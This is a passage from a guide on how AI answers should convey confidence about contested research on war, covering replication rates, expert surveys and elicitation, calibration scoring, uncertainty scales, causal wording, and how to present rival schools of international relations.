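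Their sample also contained only 15 papers from political science, a category that included public administration. About 52% of these replicated, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 77%. They excluded null results and qualitative research, so their replication rates don't apply to Fearon and Laitin's finding on the Gini index or to Layne's case studies.

Political science did better when researchers repeated the original calculations. Miske and colleagues report that 83% of the political science papers they tested were at least approximately reproducible, a figure from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones. This is a reason to trust the calculations, but most disputes about war are about how to interpret the results.

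A replication can also succeed when the causal claim is false, because the new data may contain the same confounder.

A reasonable default is to give a new, surprising finding about war roughly even odds of being true until other researchers confirm it with different data. Older claims need to be judged individually. Critics have been reanalysing the democratic peace for decades, for example, and the results of those tests are more informative about it than how often published papers hold up on average.

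### Surveying the profession

Specialists can help judge which findings to trust. The Center for Open Science reports that people in SCORE, a programme that began in 2019, predicted whether findings would replicate with 76% to 78% success. Three automated methods built for the programme were not consistently effective.

Surveys are one way to learn what specialists think. Milner, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the International Order Survey (FIOS)*, tried to contact every international relations scholar in 17 countries, and 2,021 replied. Of the respondents, 33% said they didn't use schools of thought. Another 19% were constructivists, who emphasise ideas and identities, 14% were realists, who emphasise power, and 12% were liberals, who emphasise institutions, trade and domestic politics. A model that presents the field as a debate between realists and liberals leaves out about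 three-quarters of the respondents.

Milner and colleagues also asked about some broad statements (Table 8).

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International institutions change how states behave without a world government ("modify anarchy") in important ways | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Globalization has made people better off on average | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| Domestic politics often best explains relations among states | 62% | 21% | 16% |
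| Norms and identity matter more than economic and military power for understanding international change | 34% | 31% | 35% |

None of these answers shows what scholars think about the democratic peace, the commercial peace or the link between inequality and civil war. A scholar may believe that globalization raised incomes and still doubt that it prevents war. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of scholars directly about any of the three.

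Avey and Desch (2013) put the closest question to American officials in *2011 Policymaker Survey*. They contacted 915 current and former national security officials, and 234 completed the survey. Only 56% of those who answered the question had heard of the democratic peace. Of the 124 who then rated it, 12% were very confident and 51% somewhat confident that two countries are unlikely to fight each other *because* they are democracies. Together, these two groups were about 35% of those who answered whether they had heard of it.

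Two-thirds of the officials who knew the theory had read about it in opinion pieces, while 42% had read scholarly work on it. Their confidence is evidence of what policymakers believe, and a model shouldn't present it as the view of researchers.

Milner and colleagues report a response rate of 11.6% in their text, based on 17,437 scholars, but 19.7% in one of their tables, based on 10,239. Even at the higher rate, 62% of respondents agreeing about domestic politics means that anywhere from 12% to 93% of the profession could agree, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Those extremes are very unlikely, but they show how much any estimate for the whole profession depends on assuming that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

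Researchers often check whether the scholars who answer a survey resemble those who don't by comparing their gender, rank and type of university. These checks are useful, but professors of the same rank can disagree completely about trade. Prominence may also affect who replies. *Teaching and Research Practices, Views on the Discipline, and Policy Attitudes* (Peterson, Tierney and Maliniak 2005), which covers the first of these surveys by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) Project, reports a response rate of 47% overall and 77% among the 30 living American scholars whom respondents rated most influential.

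The rate was lower in later TRIP polls of American scholars: 33% in a 2014 poll (William & Mary, *IR scholars oppose military assistance in Ukraine, military aid to Egypt*), 19% in *Snap Poll 17* (TRIP Project, 2022) and 14% in *Snap Poll 21 Report* (TRIP Project, 2024).

Only 21% of the scholars in the 2020 survey named security as their main research interest, and such a survey may not include specialists on civil war. The TRIP Project's *Snap Poll Methodology* counts people who study subjects such as ethnic conflict and democratization as international relations scholars only if they study them internationally. A developer who wanted expert opinion on inequality and civil war could therefore miss many of the right people.

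Surveys are still much better than petitions for measuring expert opinion. In 2018, 42 prominent scholars bought a newspaper advertisement defending international institutions, and 599 others later signed a petition supporting it. In *There Really is an Expert Consensus*, Parajon, Peterson and colleagues (2019) point out that the organisers' friends and former students were especially likely to hear about the petition. They asked more than 4,800 American scholars about the advertisement's central claim, that the institutions still benefited the United States. Of those who answered, 95.7% agreed, as did 90.5% of the economic conservatives among them. The signatures alone could not have shown that the view was so widely held.

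### Questioning a few specialists at length

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for recording what specialists believe and how uncertain they are. The best example in conflict research is the study by Mach and colleagues of how climate affects armed conflict within countries.

Three facilitators considered about 65 researchers and invited 12 from different disciplines who had reached different conclusions. Eleven accepted, including Marshall Burke, who had co-written a paper linking warming to civil war in Africa, and Halvard Buhaug, whose paper argued that climate was not to blame. James Fearon, whose work with David Laitin found no clear effect of income inequality, as measured by the Gini index, also took part.

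The experts reviewed the questions in advance and received a collection of the relevant literature. Each interview lasted six to eight hours. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before asking for a best estimate, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also asked the experts to assess the work of researchers they disagreed with, and posed this question: "Imagine you are wrong. Could you explain how that could be the case?" *A new approach to assessing the climate-conflict relationship* (Kraan and Mach, 2019) calls this question a "comfortable confrontation".

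The group met only after these interviews, for two days of discussion. Everyone could then revise their estimates privately, and the changes were modest. Asking people separately first makes it harder for one confident colleague to sway the rest. The facilitators analysed 950 pages of transcripts, and all 11 experts co-wrote the article.

Each expert estimated the share of conflict risk over the past century that climate had influenced. Their best estimates ran from 3% to 20%, which shows how far they disagreed. Each expert also gave a range, which shows how unsure that expert was. Every range included 10%, so someone whose best estimate was 3% could still think 10% possible.

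The experts also compiled a list of 16 possible causes of conflict, and each ranked the six they considered most influential. First place earned six points and sixth place earned one. The four causes that stood out were low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. Income inequality among individuals, listed separately, did not make the top four, which fits the statistical evidence on civil war. The published rankings are anonymous, so readers can't tell from them whether Fearon and Buhaug agreed about this.

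Each expert separately ranked the causes whose influence was most uncertain. Climate ranked low for influence but first for uncertainty. Low development ranked near the top for influence, but the experts were less certain about it than about inequality between groups, because poverty may be a proxy for something else. A model that reports only the influence ranking would omit how uncertain the experts were about each cause.

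Adding up points can also hide disagreement. If five experts put a cause first and six leave it out, it gets 30 points. A cause that eight experts put third gets 32, though nobody considers it the most important. And a ranking doesn't show whether the top cause matters slightly more than the next or ten times as much.

In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, the geographer Mike Hulme welcomed the method as better than simple head counts of experts. But he pointed out that the experts judged the effect of climate in general, including natural droughts and floods, not the effect of human-caused climate change. Readers may mistake the 3–20% for an estimate of how much conflict global warming has caused.

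He is right that the study can't separate the two. Mach and colleagues were open about defining climate broadly, so their estimate isn't wrong, but it is easy to misuse. He makes a similar mistake in his own summary, where he writes that climate influenced around 5% of conflict risk, with a range of 3% to 20%. The 5% is the experts' average estimate of something else, the share of conflicts in which climate *substantially* increased the risk. A model that retrieved his page could easily repeat the mistake.

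The study has other limits. All 11 experts worked at American or European institutions, and the facilitators favoured people who did comparative, replicable research. There is also no known true value to check their estimates against. Because the experts considered only conflict within countries, their answers don't help with the democratic peace or the commercial peace.

### Building the reference

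No panel appears to have done the same for those two theories, but a developer could organise a smaller one:

1. *Write down the exact claim.* "Trade prevents war" could become "if two neighbouring countries doubled their trade with each other, their yearly chance of a militarized dispute would fall".
2. *Summarise the evidence before asking anyone.* Group the studies by data and method, because many of them share both. Record the best study on each side and the best criticism of it. Mach and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence separately from how far researchers agreed about it, which is worth copying.
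3. *Choose people who have reached different conclusions.* Include a few methodologists who have no theory to defend.
4. *Question them separately, then let them talk, then ask again.* For each claim, ask for a probability and for what would change their mind.
5. *Keep every individual answer, not only the average.*
6. *Date the record and update it.* A new data set or a serious error in an important study is a good reason to reopen a claim.

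Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that the claim about trade is true, and their answers are 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The median is about 63%, and seven of the ten think the claim is more likely true than false. If a model gave the claim a probability of 99%, that would be higher than any of the experts' estimates.

The developer chose the panel to include both sides, so the split partly reflects whom the developer invited and doesn't show that 70% of specialists accept the claim. A panel is useful for finding the range of informed views and the reasons behind them, but the developer would need a survey to estimate how common each view is. Economics has a standing panel that regularly answers policy questions, and researchers have used it to audit language models. Conflict research appears to have no equivalent for these theories.

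A developer who can't organise a panel can collect the published positions of leading scholars on each side. This takes less work, but people who write about a dispute may hold stronger views than those who don't. The record should therefore describe the results as published positions, not as the opinion of the field.

### When most experts and the best evidence disagree

Suppose a survey finds that 80% of specialists believe trade prevents war, but a new study that handles reverse causation better than any earlier one finds no effect. A model's answer has to put either the survey or the study first.

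Developers have good reasons to favour the specialists. A single study is often wrong, and specialists may know about problems with its data that an outsider would miss. Developers who overrule specialists are also trusting their own judgement about which evidence is best.

But the 80% figure may be weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the people surveyed may work on other subjects and not have read the study. If they all formed their opinion from the same three papers, a serious flaw in those papers would undermine all their opinions.

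The specialists' opinion can therefore count against the new evidence if they have examined it and found a convincing problem, but not if they haven't seen it.

Some evidence also takes less expert judgement to assess. Ito found a coding error in Martin and colleagues' data, and it remains an error however many scholars trust their study. It undermines one of their tests, though, not the whole theory. Campbell and colleagues' claim that the democratic peace is spurious depends more on how one interprets their model, so it shouldn't displace the prevailing view by itself.

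A workable rule is to report both the research findings and expert opinion, label each, and never combine them into one number. The answer should start with the majority view unless the contrary evidence tests the same claim, has held up when independent researchers checked it, and has drawn no convincing rebuttal from specialists. If the evidence meets all three conditions, the answer should start with it and add that most specialists still disagree. Either way, the answer should explain why the evidence and the majority view differ, if anyone knows the reason. If no survey has measured what most specialists think, the model shouldn't claim that most hold a particular view and should attribute each view to the researchers who hold it.

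The rule can delay a model in adopting a more accurate view, as the research on inequality shows. Suppose most specialists in 2008 still believed that inequality had no effect on civil war. Østby had by then published evidence that gaps between groups mattered, but her data covered only some developing countries. Under this rule, a model would have started with the majority view and mentioned her work as a challenge. It could have put group inequality first only after Cederman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011, using different data from around the world. Users would have read the less accurate view first for those three years, but the rule would also have protected them from the many new findings that later fail.

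## Stating how confident an answer should be

The fifth step is to state how confident the answer is. Chatbots often do this with a single word, such as "may" in "trade may reduce the risk of conflict". A reader could take "may" to mean that the claim is only possibly true, that the effect is small, that the studies are weak or that experts disagree. Table 9 separates these four meanings for the more precise claim that more trade between two neighbouring countries lowers their yearly chance of a military conflict.

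| What "may" could refer to | What the answer could report instead |
|---|---|
| The probability that the claim is true | More likely true than false, perhaps 65% |
| The size of the effect | Small. In Martin and colleagues' model, the growth of such trade since 1970 lowered the chance in 2000 from 4.81% to 4.46% |
| The quality of the evidence | Fairly weak. There are no experiments, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero when they compared each pair only with itself |
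| Agreement among experts | Unknown. Published studies disagree, and no survey appears to have asked |

The 65% is a judgement about the evidence, and another careful reader might say 55% or 75%. The probability also depends on how large an effect the claim states. Martin and colleagues estimate a fall of about 7%, so "trade lowers the risk by at least a quarter" should have a much lower probability than "trade lowers the risk".

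A probability alone doesn't show how good the evidence is. Someone who knows nothing about a claim might give it 50%, and so might someone who has read forty good studies that split evenly. One new study should change the first person's estimate a lot and the second person's very little. Agreement among specialists doesn't show how good the evidence is either, because they can agree even when it is weak.

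### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Once a model states probabilities, a developer can check them against what turns out to be true. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often claims at that confidence are true, so about 70% of the claims it rates at 70% are true. Resolution is how much its stated confidence differs between well-supported and poorly supported claims.

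The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to claim *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Grouping the claims by their stated probability splits the score into three parts:

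Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The model gave the probability *p*ₖ to the *n*ₖ claims in group *k*, and a share *ō*ₖ of them were true. Across all groups, a share *ō* of the claims were true. The first part is the calibration error and the second is the resolution. The third depends only on the claims, so the model can't change it.

Suppose three models rate the same 20 claims, of which 12 are true. Model A gives every claim 60%. Model B gives 90% to ten claims, nine of them true, and 30% to the other ten, three of them true. Model C sorts the claims into the same two groups but gives 100% to the first group and 0% to the second (Table 10).

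| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60% for everything) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B (90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which claims to trust. A chatbot that calls every question about war "debated" has the same fault. Model C is overconfident but scores better than Model A because it separates strong claims from weak ones.

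### Scoring a claim that never resolves

The claim that democracy causes peace can never be checked the way a rain forecast can the next day, because nobody can observe the same world without democracy. The developer therefore has no outcome *o*ᵢ to put in the formula and needs a substitute.

A developer can also compare the model with a panel of experts, scoring it by its average squared distance from their estimates. The ten hypothetical experts in the previous section gave estimates from 20% to 90%, with an average of 59%. An answer of 59% gets the best possible score, 0.045, and an answer of 99% gets 0.205, so a model that is much surer than the experts scores badly. But if the experts are wrong, a model that shares their mistake scores well, so this method measures agreement with expert opinion and not calibration.

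Predictions about replications can be checked. For example, a model could give a 75% probability that the link between joint democracy and fewer disputes will reappear when researchers extend the dispute data beyond 2014. The developer would have to define success in advance, since replication rates vary widely with the definition. A successful replication would support the claim that the pattern exists, but not the claim that joint democracy causes it.

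A later meta-analysis depends less on any one study, but it may take years to appear. If the model's training data include the meta-analysis, the test measures memory, so developers should use only meta-analyses published after the training cutoff.

The last option is to test narrower predictions of the theory. For example, the democratic peace implies that no two democracies will fight a war in the next ten years. This can be checked when the decade ends, but most rival theories predict the same thing. Suppose the chance of no such war is 97% if democracy prevents war and 90% if it doesn't. Someone who was 70% sure that democracy prevents war should be only about 72% sure after a peaceful decade. If there was a war, they should drop from 70% to about 41%.

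Testing a prediction is more informative when the rival theories disagree about it. Douglas Gibler attributes the peace between democracies to settled borders, which implies that democratic neighbours with an unsettled border clash about as often as other neighbours with one. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of finding fewer clashes between the democratic neighbours if democracy causes the peace, and a 40% chance if Gibler is right. If these are the only two possibilities, finding fewer clashes would raise confidence that democracy is the cause from 70% to 82%.

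No single substitute is enough, so a sensible plan is to measure calibration on replications and narrow predictions, then check the causal claims against an expert panel, as researchers have done with economists' answers. The plan assumes that a model well calibrated on claims that can be settled is also well calibrated on the rest, which nobody can test directly.

### Scales from climate science, medicine and intelligence

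Other fields have faced the same problem and written rules for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has some of the most detailed. In the panel's rules, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine cells, and confidence rises towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. Several of the rules would improve an answer about war:

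- Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and is not a probability. Authors state a probability only if their confidence is high or very high.
- If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report just that and give no confidence level.
- "About as likely as not" must not stand in for a lack of knowledge.
- If one finding depends on another, authors rate each separately.
- Authors may state overwhelmingly supported findings as plain facts.

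Under these rules, "wars between democracies have been rare" could appear as a fact. "Promoting democracy brings peace" would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no probability.

Medical guideline panels use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and observational studies normally start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounders would have hidden the effect.

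Under GRADE, almost all research on war would start at "low". The difference between how often democratic pairs and other pairs of states go to war is large enough to raise the rating, but it rests on so few wars that reviewers might lower the rating again for imprecision. A model that used GRADE's labels would call nearly every claim about war "low", which may be accurate but does little to distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones. The reasons for raising or lowering a rating are more useful in an answer than the label.

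US intelligence agencies follow a directive called *ICD 203*, which gives seven probability terms. Table 11 compares them with the IPCC's.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
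| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call a claim with a 60% probability "likely", but climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". A model has probably learned from documents written by both groups, and its user may not know either scale.

*ICD 203* also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement, and it bars analysts from stating both in one sentence. "We have high confidence that war is unlikely" is easy to misread because some readers will notice only "high" and others only "unlikely".

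A chat answer can borrow the practices of separating probability from evidence, stating facts plainly and not inventing a number when little is known. It can't rely on a glossary, because few users would look at one. In a survey published by the CIA, analysts most often read "likely" as 70% and "may" as 50%, and they agreed less closely about "may". Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports an online quiz in which people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable.

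The simplest remedy is to put the number next to the word, as in "probably (about 65%)". When David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries, readers placed them closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words.

### Choosing the verb

The verb also expresses confidence. "Democracy causes peace" claims much more than "democracy is associated with peace". "Democracy may lead to peace" makes the causal claim tentatively.

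Earlier research found that general readers have difficulty telling softened causal wording ("may", "might") from wording about associations ("linked with"). For this reason, *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) merged the two when classifying medical abstracts and kept only direct causal wording ("lead to") separate. An answer is clearer if it addresses the pattern and the cause in separate sentences: "Pairs of democracies have had fewer disputes than other pairs. Researchers disagree about whether democracy is the reason."

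A model also can't safely copy the verb from the study it is summarising. In August 2026, Calvin Isch and colleagues published an analysis of 194,631 social science articles that relied on cross-sectional data, which are collected at one point in time without random assignment. Such data can rarely show what causes what, but 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract, according to the news site Silicon Canals. The share rose from around 20% between 1980 and 2000 to over 60% by 2024, when it was 53% in political science.

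A language model did the classifying, and checks against human coders suggest that it slightly undercounted causal language. Some articles may not have belonged in the sample, since only 68% of the prestigious-journal articles the researchers reviewed were strictly cross-sectional. Many of the best-known studies of war follow pairs of states over time, so these percentages don't describe them. Still, a causal verb in an abstract is weak evidence that the study established a cause.

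Wang and Yu (2026) examined more than 90,000 abstracts in *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* and found that less experienced authors and smaller teams used causal language more often. This could partly reflect differences in the studies themselves, but it is another reason to check a study's method before repeating its causal language.

### What readers and models do with a warning

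Isch and colleagues also tested how readers respond to causal language. They recruited 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each person one of 28 real abstracts. One group read the original, a second read a version that described only associations, and a third read the original with a note that the study alone could not establish causation. A fourth saw the note plus feedback, labelled as coming from AI, on problems with the interpretation. The researchers asked the readers to summarise the study and gave the same material to a language model, GPT-4.1. Table 12 shows how often the summaries made causal claims.

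| Version of the abstract | Readers' summaries | GPT-4.1's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with a note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with a note and "AI" feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Rewriting the abstract worked best for the readers, while the note alone had no statistically significant effect on their summaries. GPT-4.1, however, benefited a great deal from the note and very little from the rewriting. Developers should therefore give the model explicit instructions about causal claims, and the model should express caution in the main sentence of its answer instead of adding a disclaimer.

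The wording had less effect on what readers believed. Readers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence agreed less after any of the three wording changes, though on average they still agreed. None of the wording changes made a significant difference to whether readers thought that altering the supposed cause would change the outcome.

The researchers also tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions. Asking for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level produced more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts contained. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, the models sometimes introduced causal claims where the article described only an association. Asking for caution reduced unhedged causal claims to an average of 5.0% across the five models.

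Users often ask for plain language, and simplifying an answer about war could remove its caveats when the user is least able to supply them from their own knowledge.

### "Democracies do not fight"

A sentence can overstate a finding without using a causal verb. "Democracies do not fight" is a generic, a statement about a category without a word such as "some" or "most". It could mean that democracies never fight anyone, which is false, or that they rarely fight each other, which is well established. "Wars between two democracies have been rare since 1816" specifies the pair, the frequency and the period.

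Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people read such sentences by showing 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Overall, participants thought the generics applied to more people than the other versions did. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them even more broadly than laypeople did, and also rated them as more credible.

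When asked how to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose an unqualified generalization, which ChatGPT-5 chose 52% of the time. Many participants disliked "might", and one wrote that a conclusion with that word "doesn't need any study at all". The past tense helps only partly, because laypeople also read past-tense findings more broadly than the researchers did.

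Models also add generics of their own. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it used a generic, put a result in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The latter number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the numbers were 31 without that instruction and 24 with it.

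These models are now old, and a generalisation isn't always wrong. But the results suggest that asking a model for "accuracy" is too vague. A developer could instead tell it to keep the original's quantifiers and tense, and not to add recommendations.

### When the user wants advice

A model can express the right doubts in one conversation and omit them in another. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios in which a correlation did not establish a cause, such as lower labour costs at firms that had adopted AI. One prompt asked the model to examine the data academically, and another asked for advice to present at a management meeting. A response passed if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

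Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of responses passed with the academic prompt, but only 6.7% to 18.3% passed with the request for advice. Nearly all the passes on the advice request came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help justifying one, and one response in 200 passed. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", the pass rates rose to between 73.3% and 100%.

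The academic prompt also told the models to consider causal relationships, so the experiment doesn't show that an academic setting alone makes them cautious. One of the four models graded all the responses, though Okumura's blind grades matched its grades on 90% of a sample of 50. The results better support the conclusion that these models could identify the problems but rarely mentioned them unprompted when someone wanted a plan.

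Questions about war could have the same problem. "Does trade prevent war?" invites a discussion of evidence, but "How do I persuade my minister that a trade deal will keep the peace?" calls for an argument. The causal claim is equally uncertain in both, so developers should test both kinds. A model could also apply Okumura's follow-up to its own draft before answering.

### Trust and belief

Developers may worry that users will distrust an answer that admits uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments in which 4,249 people saw figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Each figure appeared alone, with a range, or with a statement that it could be higher or lower. Across the experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard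 deviations, and the verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

Showing a range around the unemployment rate also had no significant effect on trust among 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, communicating uncertainty slightly reduced trust in the number but did not reduce trust in its source.

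These results favour numbers over vague words, but the range gave readers more information than "higher or lower" did, so its advantage may not come from the numerals themselves. Results about unemployment, which officials can count, also may not apply to a disputed explanation, such as the cause of peace between democracies. Van der Bles and colleagues left the effect of describing the quality of the evidence to later research.

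Some loss of trust is also appropriate. If a claim has a 65% chance of being true, readers who were certain of it should become less certain.

Users may otherwise trust an answer too much. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to a factual question was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

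ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)|*p*ₖ − *ō*ₖ|

The error was much larger for the people than for the models. People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' usual explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that an answer it was unsure of began with "I am not sure".

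The models in this study are old, and the questions had known answers. A model's internal confidence in "democracy causes peace" may reflect only how often its training text repeated the claim, so the answer's wording should follow the reference distribution instead. The finding about length is still a useful warning, because a page of caveats might impress readers more than it cautions them.

### Whether hedging makes answers useless

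People who need to make a decision often complain that hedged answers don't help. They are right about answers like Model A's, which hedge everything equally, but a specific hedge can help a great deal. Suppose an official is considering a trade agreement that would cost $1 million a year and would save an average of $2 million a year if trade does reduce conflict. If the answer puts the probability that it does at 65%, the expected saving is $1.3 million a year, so the agreement is worth signing. If the answer says only that trade "may" reduce conflict, and the official reads this as 50%, the expected saving just equals the cost.

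Careful wording prevented some misreadings in Isch and colleagues' experiment, which partly answers the complaint that readers ignore hedges. About half of the readers wrote a causal summary of an abstract that made no causal claim, compared with 71.3% after reading the original abstract.

A hedge is most useful when it applies to a particular claim and gives the reason for doubt. A short answer can include all four parts of Table 9: "Trade between neighbours probably (about 65%) lowers their risk of conflict, but the effect looks small. The main reason for doubt is that conflict also reduces trade, and the two effects are hard to separate. Researchers disagree, and no survey shows what most of them think."

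## Presenting rival schools and writing the answer

The sixth step is to decide which positions belong in the answer, and then to write it. Chatbots often do this by going through the schools of thought in international relations, which are general ways of explaining how states behave. They write, for example, "Realists argue this, while liberals believe that." This helps someone who wants to understand the field, but it doesn't answer a question about whether trade or democracy prevents war.

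### What the schools hold

Realists start from the fact that no world government protects states from each other, a condition they call anarchy. A state can't be sure what its neighbours intend, so it arms itself, which may frighten them into arming too. Realists disagree about how much power states seek. Kenneth Waltz thought that most want enough to be safe, while John Mearsheimer argues that great powers seek as much as they can get. Many realists expect trade to matter little once security is at stake, and some think that depending on a rival makes conflict more likely. Realists would reject the common description of their theory as a taste for war. Waltz and Mearsheimer were among 33 scholars who bought a newspaper advertisement in 2002 to oppose invading Iraq.

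Liberals in this field argue that a state's behaviour depends on which domestic groups its government answers to, and that trade and international institutions can make cooperation worth more than fighting. They are not necessarily on the political left. Most accept that states compete and that institutions sometimes fail. The democratic peace and the commercial peace both grew out of this tradition.

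Constructivists argue that what states want and fear depends on shared ideas about who they are and how they should behave. Alexander Wendt's example is that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. Constructivists accept that weapons matter, but they think the relationship between two states determines how threatening the weapons seem. On this view, trade would bring peace if it changed how two peoples saw each other, and might otherwise have no effect.

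Marxists trace war to the way societies produce and divide wealth, but summarizing their view as "trade causes war" would misdescribe many of them. Lenin argued in 1916 that the capitalist powers were fighting the First World War over colonies, markets and places to invest. Karl Kautsky, also a Marxist, had suggested in 1914 that capitalists in different countries might cooperate to exploit the rest of the world. A Marxist can therefore accept that rich trading states rarely fight each other, and still object to calling this peace if the same states use force against poorer ones.

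A developer can check such descriptions by showing them to adherents of each school, mixed with descriptions by other adherents. If the readers can easily pick out the model's version, it probably needs more work.

### Why a school is not a finding

In the 2020 survey of international relations scholars, a third used no school of thought and 12% called themselves liberals. The 12% doesn't measure how many believe democracy prevents war, because scholars who aren't liberals can accept some or all of that claim. A realist can agree that democracies rarely fight each other but attribute the peace to common enemies, while a constructivist can agree that democracy is the reason but think it works through a shared identity instead of cautious voters.

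Many findings also fit no single school. In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's model of trade and war, governments can't trust each other's claims, as a realist might assume, but trade between two countries makes peace more likely, as a liberal might expect. The research on poor ethnic groups and civil war fits none of the four schools neatly, because the schools developed mainly to explain relations between states.

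A school can help explain why someone expects an effect. The confidence an answer expresses in that effect should depend on the evidence for the particular claim, not on the size of the school.

### Choosing the positions

The following procedure works for all three theories:

1. *List the possible answers to the exact question.* For trade, these are that it lowers the risk of conflict, that it raises the risk, and that it makes little difference. Chatbots often forget the last one because no school is named after it.
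2. *Merge positions that differ only in their reasons.* Two researchers who think trade lowers the risk, one because of exporters and the other because of investors, hold the same position on whether it does.
3. *Keep a position if researchers who know the evidence still defend it and leaving it out would change what the user concludes.* The idea that settled borders explain the democratic peace passes this test. Thomas Friedman's theory about McDonald's does not.
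4. *Start with the position that the evidence and the specialists favour.* Where the two conflict, the rule from the section on expert opinion decides which comes first. The objection that should reduce the user's confidence most comes next.
5. *State how well supported each position is.* Length is a poor signal, because an unfamiliar minority view may take more words to explain than a familiar majority one.

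### Three ways to weigh them

The fifth instruction requires a rule for how much weight to give each position. Table 13 applies three possible rules to the democratic and commercial peace.

| Rule | Democratic peace | Commercial peace |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each position | Makes the rarity of wars between democracies look open to serious doubt | Tends to set "trade prevents war" against "trade causes war" and squeeze out "trade makes little difference" |
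| Weight by share of experts | Can't be applied, because no representative survey has asked | Can't be applied, for the same reason |
| Weight by evidence | States the pattern as a fact and democracy as a likely but disputed reason for it | States confidently that war reduces trade, and tentatively that trade reduces conflict |

Another problem with giving rival explanations equal space is that each one's share depends on how the writer groups them, even when the evidence is the same. Democracy gets half the space if an answer contrasts it with "something else" as the cause of the peace, but only a fifth if the answer lists settled borders, common enemies, capitalism and American power separately.

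Weighting each school by the share of experts who support it avoids this when a good survey exists, and it keeps developers from promoting their favourite theory. But it can give the most weight to a theory that is popular among experts and wrong.

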